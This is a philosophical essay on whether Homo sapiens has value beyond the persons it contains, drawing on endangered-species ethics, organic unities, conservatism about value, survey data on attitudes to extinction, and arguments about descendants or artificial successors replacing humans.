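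How close a child in the fiftieth generation is to being a person depends on how we measure closeness. One possible measure is how many of her genes would have to be different, and by that measure she is as close as a child in the first generation. Another is how much of history would have to be different. Without the virus, her ancestors would have led different lives and had children with different people, so she would probably never have been born. To imagine *her* as a person, we would have to keep the virus and add a rare mutation that repaired the defect in her parents' egg and sperm.

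Both answers are awkward for Kagan. If we go by genes, the child has a high status because of an ability that nobody has had for over a thousand years. If we go by history, the status of humans slowly declines with each generation even though their minds stay the same.

The possibility of gene therapy does little to distinguish the child from a dog. DeGrazia argues that even if nobody could have started life with different genes, someone's genes can change later without turning her into somebody else. So a treatment could make the child a person, but a more advanced one could do the same for a dog. The child may be closer to being a person, if repairing one defect takes less than rebuilding a dog's brain, but nobody in her world can invent either treatment.

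Even if Kagan gave the survivors the highest status he could, they would have it as individuals. If the same virus infected the Atlans, the intelligent aliens in the psychologists' studies, they would have the same claim to special status. On modal personism, a world of unreasoning humans may be better than a world of equally happy chimpanzees, but it is not better than a world of unreasoning Atlans.

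### From a world without reason to a world with it

So there is a strong case that the species by itself is worth little. It doesn't follow that it adds little when persons are present, or that nothing would be missing if successors took our place. Something can be bad on its own and still improve a whole, as salt improves soup. Finneron-Burns comes close to making this inference when she says that extinction would be uniquely bad because of our abilities, and not because there is "something inherently better about homo sapiens". But she also thinks it may matter to us that humans are the ones who have these abilities, and the two thoughts are compatible.

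Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized arguments of this form long before he wrote about animals. His best-known target is James Rachels's argument about two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns the boy. The other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, even when a doctor is deciding how a patient should die. Kagan objects that this assumes each factor makes a separate contribution, which is the same in every case and is added to the others. If factors can interact, a difference that doesn't matter in the drowning case could still matter in a hospital.

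Kagan's own later rule multiplies a gain in well-being by moral status, so the two factors interact. When there is nothing to gain, the result is zero whatever the status, but that doesn't show that status never makes a difference. Being human might work in a similar way. Suppose that a world of persons is worth 100 and that everything persons do is worth a fifth more when they are human. Being human then adds 20 to the value of a world of persons, for a total of 120. A world of unreasoning humans is worth 0, the same as an empty planet, because without persons there is no value to multiply.

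The British philosopher G. E. Moore made a related point in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He warns against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. When it is worth more or less than that, philosophers call it an *organic unity*. Moore's example is the awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little or no value, and merely being conscious of something often has very little value too. But he thinks that seeing the beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the two.

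*Brown and Moore vs Dancy* (2009) illustrates the idea with numbers. A man enjoys believing that a woman admires him. His pleasure scores 5, and her admiration, if it is real, also scores 5. Together they might be worth 20 instead of 10, presumably because his pleasure does not rest on a delusion. If she is indifferent to him, which scores 0, the combination is worth only 3. If she loathes him, which scores −5, it is worth −10, although the sum would be 0.

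Moore also says that a good thing combined with an indifferent thing can be worth immensely more than the good thing alone. The virus case leaves this possibility open. Persons may be good and the species indifferent, yet human persons may still be better than either fact would suggest. Moore would insist that the species gains no value of its own by being part of this whole, just as, he says, neither of two stones is itself two. So the end of *Homo sapiens* could make the world worse even if the species has no final value.

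It also matters whether the species is part of something valuable or only a means to it. If humans are valuable because they produce science and music, then successors who produce the same science and music will do just as well, because a means can be replaced without losing what it was for. But Moore points out that a whole can't exist without its parts. If what we value is human beings making music, aliens can't supply it, however well they play.

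The philosopher Jonathan Dancy describes such cases differently, because he thinks the value of a part can change with its surroundings. He could say that being human has no value in a world without reason but a good deal of value in a world with it. *Two kinds of holism about values* compares the two accounts and favors Moore's, in which the parts keep the same value everywhere. The inference from the virus fails on both accounts, so the choice between them doesn't matter here.

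Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions Moore's principle. But rejecting the principle would not make the inference valid. Someone who thinks every total is a sum can add a third item, the fact that the persons are human, and give it a value of 20. The sum is then 0 for the species, 100 for the persons and 20 for their being human. The virus removes the third item along with the persons, so we still can't learn what that item is worth from a world of the virus's victims.

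The opposite mistake is equally possible. Even if it would be a tragedy for the last unreasoning humans to die out, it doesn't follow that the human species adds as much value to a world of beings who can reason, where other things might make up for its absence.

Even if the species could add value when combined with the power to reason, we would still need grounds for thinking that it does. Moore's example is convincing because the connection between beauty and awareness is easy to see. Anyone who makes a similar claim about humans has to explain what being human contributes to thought or music that being an Atlan would not.

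One candidate is history, since it may be good that the descendants of the people who began our sciences and arts continue them. Frick's generations are a useful test of this because they are human and rational but know of no history of their own. If you would prefer a future with the aliens who settled near the last humans, learned our languages and look after our libraries, then knowledge of our past matters more to you than membership of our species. You might still wish that the librarians were human, and the virus case does not show that you would be wrong.

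## An endangered species: can a species be valuable in itself?

The last 200 members of a species of vole live on a small island. Only a specialist could tell them from the common voles on the mainland, and they feel pain and pleasure no more keenly. A flood is about to drown them and 200 of the common voles, and a warden can save only one group. Most people would want her to save the island voles. Both groups have the same amount to lose, so something other than the animals' interests must explain the choice. In 1980, the conservation biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox wrote, "Death is one thing; an end to birth is something else".

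If the warden's reason for saving the voles is that their species is valuable in itself, *Homo sapiens* may be valuable in the same way. The warden is human, so her reason can't be loyalty to her own species. An alien could therefore have the same reason to save us.

She might have other reasons to save the island voles. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1995) lists the usual ones. A wild species might yield a medicine, help hold an ecosystem together like a rivet in an airplane, or teach us about evolution. But some species do none of these things. Rolston's example is the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an increasingly endangered weed that looks much like its common relatives. He says its extinction might be good riddance as far as humans are concerned, but he still thinks we should save it.

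In 1973 the philosopher Richard Sylvan imagined the last human on Earth spending his final days painlessly destroying every living thing he can. No human will ever use or miss what he destroys. If you think he does wrong even when he uproots the last beggar's-tick, you probably think some living things have final value.

### Zebras and humans

Psychologists have some evidence about how much people care when a species ends. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's, asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

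The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who thinks the second is greater must care about something besides the number of deaths. The psychologists describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

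| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 50 of 213 (23.5%) | 27 of 144 (18.8%) |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 98 of 221 (44.3%) | 55 of 159 (34.6%) |
| Catastrophe makes humans sterile | 97 of 208 (46.6%) | 44 of 153 (28.8%) |
| Kills humans, with a reminder to consider the long term | 97 of 193 (50.3%) | 58 of 147 (39.5%) |
| Kills humans, who would otherwise have a wonderful future | 165 of 215 (76.7%) | 105 of 157 (66.9%) |

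So people were almost twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. This doesn't mean they would rather lose humans than zebras, since no participant compared the two. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people feel more strongly for human victims, and that the horror of billions of deaths distracts them from what happens afterwards. The British results for sterility support this, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when nobody died. The increase among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

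The zebra result is some evidence that people care about species, but participants may also have been thinking of the future zebras who would never live, or of how much they like looking at zebras. The human versions are even weaker evidence that people care about the species, because in each of them the end of *Homo sapiens* is also the end of all known persons, and nobody in the study considered a future with successors.

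In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly. In their surveys, 68.6% of 185 Americans and 69.9% of 143 Chinese participants said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure in our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Successors could preserve the progress, and the badness of the pain does not depend on species. It is less clear whether the duty to future generations requires them to be human.

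### A lineage with a good of its own

Rolston thinks the warden should save the island voles because a species is, in a sense, a living thing, and matters more than any single vole. He sees a species as a lineage that persists for thousands or millions of years by passing from one organism to the next. Each vole, a "token" of the type, inherits a form of life, lives it out and hands it on. Rolston argues that a species resists extinction by reproducing with variation, just as a vole resists death by eating and running from owls. In an earlier article with the same title, *Duties to endangered species* (1985), he says that humans do wrong by "stopping the historical flow in which the vitality of life is laid".

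Some philosophers would instead appeal to the warden's character and say that a decent person doesn't carelessly destroy things. Rolston replies that destroying something worthless isn't indecent, so this explanation works only if the species already has value.

The usual objection to Rolston is that species have no interests. Joel Feinberg, Lilly-Marlene Russow and Elliott Sober have each made a version of it. Feinberg held that only individuals with interests can have rights, and that our duty to protect endangered species is a duty to future humans. Rolston grants that "species, as such, don't care", so he needs to show that something can still be good for a species.

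The example of plants doesn't help him. Sunlight is good for an oak even though the oak doesn't care, but an oak has leaves because leaves helped earlier oaks survive and reproduce. Species don't have parts that evolved to keep the species going, and natural selection often favors traits that are bad for the species. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs that other males have fathered, which leaves fewer lions but lets him father his own cubs sooner. A species usually lasts because its members reproduce, and none of them does so for the sake of the species. Saying that a species "resists" extinction is a metaphor, so it can't show that the species has a good of its own.

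Extinction does not harm the individual voles in any additional way either. The philosopher Catia Faria points out on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that the last member of a species loses no more by dying than the millions that died before it.

Faria also objects to the broader claim that species have impersonal value. Lions lived in southern Europe until people wiped them out around the end of the first century. If the value of a species outweighed human well-being, we would have to bring the lions back, however many people and livestock they attacked. If it mattered less than that, we would still have some reason to regret their disappearance, even if it was good for everyone concerned. Faria finds both implications odd. But many people do regret the lions' disappearance, and they can consistently be glad that no lions live near Athens today. The objection is therefore strong only against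 those who think species matter more than people.

If Rolston is right that a lineage has a good of its own, then *Homo sapiens* has one, and even an alien would have a reason not to cut our lineage short. But the alien would have the same reason to protect the beggar's-tick, a weed. If human extinction is much worse than the extinction of a weed, Rolston's account of lineages doesn't explain why.

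### Rarity, beauty, history and diversity

A species could instead have final value in the way the Sphinx does, because of features such as its age and beauty.

Rarity most obviously distinguishes the island voles, but it isn't enough to make them valuable. The smallpox virus is now extremely rare, and few people think this makes it valuable. Rarity seems to increase the value of things that are already good. If successors took over, human beings would be rarer than ever, but an alien would mind losing the last few only if it saw some other value in them.

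Russow thought that when we value a species, we mostly value the beauty of its individual members. That explains why we value tigers, but it can't explain the warden's choice, because the island voles look just like the others. Beauty is also a reason to preserve humans only for those who find us beautiful. Williams's kindly aliens, whose faces are full of worms, might find our faces as revolting as we find theirs.

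History is a more promising source of a species' value. The island voles may have lived apart from their mainland cousins since the last ice age, and a perfect copy of them would lack that past, just as a perfect copy of the Sphinx would not be 4,500 years old. But every living species has a long history, and if common ancestry goes back to the first life on Earth, all lineages are equally old. Our history stands out because of what persons did in it, such as inventing writing and abolishing slavery.

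Still, they are things that *human* persons did, and no successor could have done them. A museum might keep the desk at which a peace treaty was signed, even though destroying it wouldn't undo the peace. Someone could want to keep *Homo sapiens* for a similar reason, because its members did those things. But the desk itself was there at the signing, whereas the humans of the year 5000 will not have taken part in any of those events. They will be connected to them by descent and by memory. Successors could share the memory, so the strength of this reason depends on how much descent matters.

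Diversity explains the warden's choice, since the flood would leave the world with one fewer kind of vole. But the number of kinds depends partly on biologists' decisions. Rolston mentions two rare mallows, one from Illinois and one from Virginia, that some botanists count as two species and others as one. Reclassifying the Virginia mallows shouldn't make the death of them all a smaller loss. It seems better to measure diversity by how much things differ from one another, but by that standard the loss of the island voles is tiny.

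Humans do better by that standard as long as nothing else on Earth has a mind like ours, but successors would weaken the case. Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*) agrees that something valuable would be lost if we filled the planet with identical artificial beings, however happy. But he points out that humans differ only within narrow limits and share much the same bodies, goals and interests. He thinks we could use the same resources to create far more varied artificial beings. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings who will be worse off just to add variety.

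### Keeping this one

Imagine that a breeder offers the warden a new species of vole to replace the island voles. The new voles are healthier, prettier and just as different from the common kind. The number of species would stay the same and the world would be slightly more beautiful, but many people would still want to keep the old voles.

G. A. Cohen defends that preference in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), where he describes a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. The bias can come from a personal tie, like the family's to its grandfather's table, or from valuing something as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. If you say of a car, "I shall value this until something better comes along," you don't cherish it. Cohen says the same of someone who would happily swap a Tintoretto for a slightly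 better Picasso.

Aliens have no personal tie to humanity, but they could still cherish it, just as people all over the world can cherish a Tintoretto without having any connection to Venice. An alien who cherished humanity would have a reason not to exchange us for an equally good species, or even for a slightly better one. Of the reasons that someone outside our species could share, this one comes closest to explaining why replacing us with equally good successors might be a loss. Philosophers dispute its assumption that a species is a particular thing, like a painting, and not just a category.

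Others have tried to explain Cohen's examples without his bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that historical significance can explain many of them. If the old painting is better than its replacement once we count its history, keeping it is choosing the more valuable thing. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks the reason to keep things comes from our attachment to them, since breaking an attachment is painful. If Quigley is right, this reason is absent in the quiet end, where the last humans don't mind that no more will be born.

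In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel distinguishes three ways to justify the bias and prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which focuses on how a choice affects the valuable object itself. This suits things that we can make better or worse off, but Rolston had trouble with the question of whether a species is one of them.

Cohen's bias also favors whoever is already here. Suppose the successors have replaced us and built their own civilization, and somebody then proposes to replace them with humans. The successors could cite Cohen in their defense, just as we could have earlier. So his view can give humans a reason not to trade their future for one with only successors, but it doesn't follow that the human future is better, since V(both) and V(only persons) might be equal.

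### Does humanity have final value?

Frick applies the idea of final value directly to humanity, which he compares to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. His argument, as Fanciullo presents it, is roughly this:

1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake.
2. Responding properly to that kind of value involves being disposed to make sure that the valuable thing survives.
3. So we have a reason to prevent human extinction, in addition to any reason that comes from the happiness of future people.

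Frick thinks this reason would presumably be outweighed or canceled if all our descendants would have lives not worth living.

Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity consists of the capacities Frick admires, such as language and rational thought, it could continue without any humans. Frick could reply by distinguishing the thing that has value from the features that make it valuable. A Tintoretto is valuable because it is beautiful, but if it burns, the beauty of other paintings doesn't make up for the loss. In the same way, *Homo sapiens* might be valuable because its members can reason and make music, and its loss might still matter even if other species can do both.

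This is a good reply if the other species exists anyway. If humans and Atlans both have the capacities, human extinction leaves one valuable species instead of two. But suppose the Atlans will exist only if humans make room for them. There will then be one valuable species whatever we choose, and premise 1 gives us no reason to prefer ours. Frick would have to add something like Cohen's bias toward what already exists to provide such a reason.

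It's also doubtful that the species itself has these capacities. Individual people speak and compose, and groups of people build up a language or a musical tradition over centuries. A tradition can pass to people who aren't descended from those who began it. Most English speakers today have few or no ancestors from medieval England, but the language didn't die out when others took it up. If what Frick admires is human civilization, then successors who learned our languages and continued our sciences could keep alive what *Homo sapiens* started.

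The same is true of a related proposal. In a paper announced by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. He wants an alternative to adding up happiness, partly because a huge dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia. But persons of any species engage in rational activity.

### Does it matter when a species ends?

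Every species, including ours, dies out eventually, so the practical question is whether it would be better for us to last longer. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humans die out.

You may be glad that tigers have existed without thinking it would be better if ten times as many had lived at once. Why, then, would it be better for tigers to exist for ten times as long? Finneron-Burns describes a similar challenge, which Frick calls the Argument from Additional Lives. If the point of avoiding extinction is to have more happy people, it would be no worse for many trillions to live at once and then die out than for the same number to live in successive generations.

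Frick replies that we can want something we cherish, like the Sphinx, to last without wanting more of it. Lenman can accept that. He thinks it is perfectly reasonable for us, from where we stand, to care about what comes after us. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children to whom they can leave what they value. The wish can go too far, as when people have children however badly the children's lives will go.

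To refute Lenman, Frick would have to show that a universe in which humans last a million years is better than one in which they last half as long, even from the standpoint of someone who lives in neither. The comparison with the Sphinx doesn't show this. And if Lenman is right that we want successors so that someone will think about us and our work, aliens with a copy of Shakespeare could do that.

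### How much would it be worth?

Fanciullo has a different complaint about views like Frick's. Anyone who thinks the existence of humanity has value of its own, in addition to the welfare of the people in it, needs to say how much value it has.

He imagines a row of possible futures, from one in which everyone's life is barely worth living to one in which everyone's life is just short of worth living. Each future differs from the next by a single life. He compares each of them with a peaceful extinction, in which people stop having children. Anyone who counts only welfare will say that a future is better than extinction if its total welfare is positive, and worse if it is negative.

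Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and that humanity's existence is worth another 100.

| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Total welfare | Total with humanity's value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

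Extinction scores 0, so it is the better option if fewer than 450 of the lives are worth living. If humanity were worth 300, the threshold would be 350. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such figures.

One response is that humanity has its extra value only when total welfare isn't negative. Fanciullo replies that the extra value would then make a difference only when total welfare was exactly zero, so he thinks it must be tiny.

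That doesn't follow, because he compares each future only with extinction. An extra value in humanity's existence could still make a large difference when we compare the human future with the successors' future. Suppose humans would have a total welfare of 50 and their successors 100. If humanity's existence is worth an extra 100, the human future is better by 150 to 100, although both are better than an empty planet.

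Another response is that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo borrows Parfit's comparison of Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have settled it. But at some point in the series the futures become definitely worse than extinction, and he thinks that point would be just as arbitrary.

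He admits that none of this shows that the views are false. There may be a fact about how much humanity is worth that we can't discover. We face the same difficulty whenever we weigh very different goods. Nobody can say exactly how many people's bus fares a city should raise to save a medieval church, but we don't conclude that the church is worthless. Still, someone who opposes replacing humans with happier successors needs at least a rough idea of how much happier the successors would have to be to justify the replacement, and defenders of humanity's final value haven't supplied one.

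The views Fanciullo criticizes also don't all attach value to our species. He counts humanity as extinct only if there are neither humans nor anyone relevantly close to them, so his "humanity" may include posthumans. He discusses Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard's view that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for the future of our species, because their sacrifices would no longer be worthwhile. Whether successors to our species could make them worthwhile presumably depends on what those people hoped for. A woman who planted an oak for anyone who might like to sit under it would be happy to see an alien there, but not if she had planted it for her own descendants.

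### How many humans would be enough?

Even if *Homo sapiens* has a great deal of final value, we may not need many humans to preserve it. Nobody thinks that a world with a million tigers would contain ten times as much of the value of the tiger *species* as a world with 100,000. Shiller suggests that humanity's artificial successors could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He thinks that if preserving a species has any inherent value, having more members than that is unlikely to matter.

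Thomas Hurka's article *Value and Population Size* (1983) begins with the observation that Leibniz, Kant and Thomas Aquinas all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species, as Grill (2015) notes in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*. Hurka argued that an additional person adds more value to the world when the population is small than when it is large.

An invented curve shows what this could mean for the value of a species. Let the share of that value which *n* humans secure be

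1 − e^(−n/10,000)

| Number of humans | Share of the species' value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |
| 8 billion | practically 100% |

On this curve, 50,000 of the eight billion humans alive today are enough to secure over 99% of the value of *Homo sapiens*. So if successors replaced everyone else, less than 1% of that value would be lost, and the successors could have nearly all of the Earth.

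Choosing a number larger than 10,000 would only make the problem arise at a larger population, because any curve that levels off has the same result at some point. One could object that 10,000 is too small, since Frick wants humanity to flourish, and 50,000 people couldn't keep thousands of languages alive or run a particle accelerator. They might also all die in one epidemic, which is a practical reason to have more of them. But if we replace 10,000 with 100 million, 500 million humans secure 99.3% of the value, and that is still only about one in sixteen of the people alive now.

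The problem disappears if being human adds value to each person's life and achievements instead of adding a lump of value to the world. In the last section's example, a world of persons is worth 100, and everything they do is worth a fifth more if they are human. Suppose that only 50,000 of eight billion persons are human. If the extra 20 is a lump that follows the curve, they secure 19.87 of it. If it is proportional to the share of persons who are human, and everyone does equally well, they secure about 0.0001. Anyone horrified by the thought of a token population should therefore prefer the view that being human adds value to each life and achievement. But the warden never claimed that a vole's life goes better because it is an island vole, and the value of endangered species can't explain why a symphony is better for having a human composer.

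### One species among millions

The argument from endangered species is meant to give us a reason to preserve every species, or nearly every species, including *Homo sapiens*. But then human extinction would be one loss among a great many. Rolston estimates that 98% of the species that have ever lived on Earth are extinct.

Humans also cause many extinctions. Rolston wrote in 1995 that the United States had lost at least 500 species, subspecies and varieties of animals since 1600, when the natural number would have been about ten. Of 68 bird species found only in Hawaii, 41 were extinct or nearly so. He cited estimates that the world might lose around 20% of its species within a few decades if nothing changed. Anyone who gives every species the same value has to weigh preserving one species, ours, against those losses. Rolston also thinks the process that forms new species matters more than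 any particular species it has formed, and that process might go better without us.

Humans can protect other species as well as destroy them, and so far they are the only animals that try to protect them. That would be a reason to keep humans for their usefulness, though successors might protect other species better.

Humans are plausibly worth far more than voles and beggar's-ticks, but the obvious grounds for thinking so are reason, art and morality, and successors could have all of those. If we rely instead on the value that all species share, a world with only the stadium's 50,000 humans would contain nearly all the value of our species, and those humans could hardly endanger any other species.

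## Descendants who belong to another species

A million years from now, a woman is teaching her daughter to read. She descends from people alive today, through about forty thousand generations. In every generation, parents raised children much like themselves, and nobody died early to make room for anyone else. But small genetic changes have built up, and she couldn't have fertile children with any of us. By the interbreeding test, *Homo sapiens* has undergone phyletic extinction.

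Suppose that the woman in the valley and her contemporaries are persons, live as long and as well as we do, and are as numerous as we are. The aliens who settled beside the last humans also met those conditions, but they were strangers who learned our languages, whereas the woman is descended from us.

Genetic engineers could produce people like her much faster than evolution would. Morton (2018), in *Species Identity*, estimates that within a couple of centuries at most there will be creatures as different from us as we are from the australopithecines, our small-brained relatives who walked upright in Africa over two million years ago.

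### Looking for the last human

If the end of *Homo sapiens* is a loss, it seems fair to ask when the loss happens. The interbreeding test does not give a clear date. People halfway between us and the woman might be able to have children with both us and her. By that test they would belong to our species and to hers, even though she and we belong to different species. Any line between the two species would have to separate parents from their own children, who would differ from them no more than children differ from their parents now.

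The lineage definition may give a different answer. The woman's ancestors form a single chain of populations that never split. On versions of the definition where a lineage ends only when it splits or dies out, she still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, however much she differs from us. So the species is extinct on only one of the two definitions, although the facts of her life are the same on both. Anyone who thinks a great deal of value depends on the survival of the species has to say which definition they mean, and why that one matters.

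They don't have to name a date. Latin turned into Italian so gradually that no Roman mother noticed her child speaking a new language, but nobody grows up speaking Latin now, and a classicist can be sorry about that. The absence of a sharp line shows only that the loss, if there is one, is gradual. In the earlier example, being human added 20 to a world of persons worth 100. It's hard to believe that the whole 20 disappears in one generation. If it declines evenly over forty thousand generations, the loss per generation is only 0.0005. But then the value depends on how closely people resemble us, and the species boundary has no special importance.

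The comparison with languages also suggests that phyletic extinction is a smaller loss than terminal extinction. Etruscan, the language of the Romans' northern neighbors, left no daughter languages, while Latin left Italian, French, Spanish and several others. Most people would probably say that less of Latin is gone than of Etruscan.

### What we changed into

Bostrom would see no catastrophe in the valley, since he cares about "what we changed into", not whether biologists would still call it the same species. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would agree with him about a case where *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species of *Homo*, and she takes this as a sign that the species itself is not what people care about.

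Her version of the case makes agreement too easy, because she assumes that evolution would probably give the new species greater abilities than ours. But natural selection favors whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and some fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes. Bostrom's own list of disasters includes a future in which humans evolve to be numerous but unintelligent. The people in the valley are a better test because they are no more capable than we are, so their abilities can't make up for the loss of our species.

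Finneron-Burns's definition has the awkward result that there is no humanity in the valley. She holds that humanity needs human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, and she uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens*. She could avoid this result by going back to the broader scientific sense of "human", which covers the whole genus. The broader sense would also fit her explanation of why bodies matter. She says we feel a kinship with our own kind, and people can surely feel kinship with their own descendants.

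Morton thinks kinship should depend on outlook rather than biology. He starts from an idea associated with Parfit, that what matters about a future person is whether she shares your point of view and carries on your aims, not whether she is literally you. Morton extends this from individuals to species. We care about future humans, he says, because they will see the world much as we do, and because they and we will think of each other as "us". Suppose instead that our descendants torture children as an art form and regard their ancestors as deluded primitives, while a rival species not descended from us supports what we care about most. Morton thinks we should then do what we can now to help the rivals.

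Morton also considers descendants much wiser than we are. They probably wouldn't share all our values, because they would have thought things through more deeply. But their values might have developed from ours, and if so, he thinks we should make sacrifices if necessary to leave them a suitable planet.

The case of the child torturers shows that descent isn't enough to earn our loyalty, but descent could still count for something. A mother may help the police catch her murderous son and still care more about him than about other murderers. To find out whether descent matters, we should compare descendants and strangers who are equally decent, and many people would then favor the descendants. That preference gives us no reason to favor *Homo sapiens* over the woman in the valley, since she is a descendant.

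Nobody has published figures on how many philosophers agree with Bostrom. Torres's survey, which Daily Nous announced, had roughly 50 questions, some of them about phyletic extinction. Torres's late-2025 CV lists no paper that reports the results. The answers might be hard to interpret anyway. One philosopher who commented on the announcement pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with humanity.

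### Agar's human standpoint

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that turning into another species could be bad for us even if the new species had nothing wrong with it. He is arguing against *radical enhancement*. In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), an article summarizing his book *Humanity's End*, he defines this as raising our abilities far above what is currently possible for human beings. His position, which he calls *species-relativism*, is that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another.

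A blog post about the book, *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), sets out his reasoning in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honors their values, and should not pursue what doesn't.
2. Some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who don't belong to the human species.
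4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

The conclusion is stronger than the word "may" in step 4 seems to allow. Agar appeals to the precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be enough reason to avoid a policy. The blog post uses the philosopher Neil Manson's point that this principle is only a template. Someone who uses it has to say how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what we should do to prevent it. Staying as we are is also risky if enhanced people would be better at surviving a plague or an asteroid.

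Agar (2014) clarifies his view in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, a public letter to John Danaher, who had written several articles about his work. Agar says there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or even a chimpanzee, but given what he values, it would be a mistake for him to become either. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and we love our families in distinctively human ways. He thinks those who favor radical enhancement underestimate how much of this we would lose.

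A posthuman might reply that we will see things differently once we are wiser, as children do when they grow up. Agar accepts that children should defer to the adults they will become, which is why parents don't let eight-year-olds marry. But most children want to grow up. An adult with no plans to become posthuman doesn't have that reason to accept a posthuman's verdict that her marriage or her love of Austen is worthless. *Destiny and Desire*, an article on how to think about such choices, points out that radical enhancement would change the standards we use to judge it, so the posthuman's approval of the change is no more neutral than our disapproval.

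Danaher asked why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar answered that dementia is something to prevent whether it comes on suddenly or slowly. He is right that slowness doesn't make a bad outcome good. If our descendants became slightly crueler every century, they would end up just as cruel as if they had changed overnight. But dementia is terrible because someone loses abilities and memories. In the valley, nobody has lost anything, since each generation kept the kind of mind it grew up with.

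Danaher also raised the case of children who are posthuman from birth, and Agar agreed that they wouldn't suffer the losses he describes. Agar added that there is nothing wrong with preferring to have human children, because children whose minds were far beyond ours might regard us as "contemptibly primitive". That is a good reason for parents today to refuse a drastic change in their children, but it doesn't apply in the valley, because no parents there ever had a child they couldn't understand.

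Using Agar's argument to defend *Homo sapiens* faces a more basic problem. He fears changes in what people can appreciate and whom they can love, but these can occur without a change of species, and vice versa. The table describes four imagined groups of descendants.

| | Austen's novels still move them | Austen's novels mean nothing to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Can have children with today's humans** | People much like us | People with enhanced brains and otherwise ordinary bodies |
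| **Cannot have children with today's humans** | People with rearranged chromosomes and minds like ours | Posthumans who differ from us in body and mind |

Agar's examples give us a reason to regret the two groups in the right-hand column, although one of them still counts as our species by the interbreeding test. They give us no reason to regret the people with rearranged chromosomes, who belong to another species by that test but would still cry at weddings as we do. Agar thinks species boundaries are more likely to matter morally than cultural ones, and perhaps large differences of mind usually come with differences of species. If so, a difference of species would be a useful warning sign, but the loss would still be a loss of shared experience.

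### Keeping human nature because it is ours

Pugh and colleagues wrote their account of partiality for humanity to see whether it could justify resisting enhancement. Opponents of enhancement often say human nature is valuable in itself, but struggle to explain why the accidental products of evolution should be so valuable. An appeal to partiality avoids this problem. We might want to keep our nature because it is ours, even if changing it would be an improvement.

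Williams and G. A. Cohen hinted at this view. Williams warned that hopes for self-improvement can come dangerously close to self-hatred. Cohen said he wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, since traits such as envy are part of the package we cherish. Pugh and colleagues reply that people who try to improve themselves don't necessarily hate what they are now. Some enhancements also preserve things we already value. For example, a drug that slowed aging would let people keep their memory and eyesight for longer.

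A defender of partiality for humanity still has to show how it differs from racism. If one person is drowning on one side of a pier and two on the other, you may be permitted to save the one because he is your brother, but not because he is of your race. The philosopher John Cottingham proposed that a partiality is justified if it would have a place in most plausible plans for a flourishing human life. He argued that racial partiality fails this test because the evidence suggests that people flourish more without it. Pugh and colleagues object that this test would excuse racism in any society where racism helped people flourish. They prefer to ground partiality in relationships that are valuable for their own sake, so they turn to our shared history. They admit that Cottingham himself doubts whether partiality for humanity can be justified at all.

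Even if it can be, they think it only limits enhancement, because our duties to persons come first. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued that technology will increasingly allow small groups to destroy humanity, and that using technology to improve human morality may be the only way to stop them. If that is true, the need to prevent such destruction would outweigh a weak reason to keep our nature as it is.

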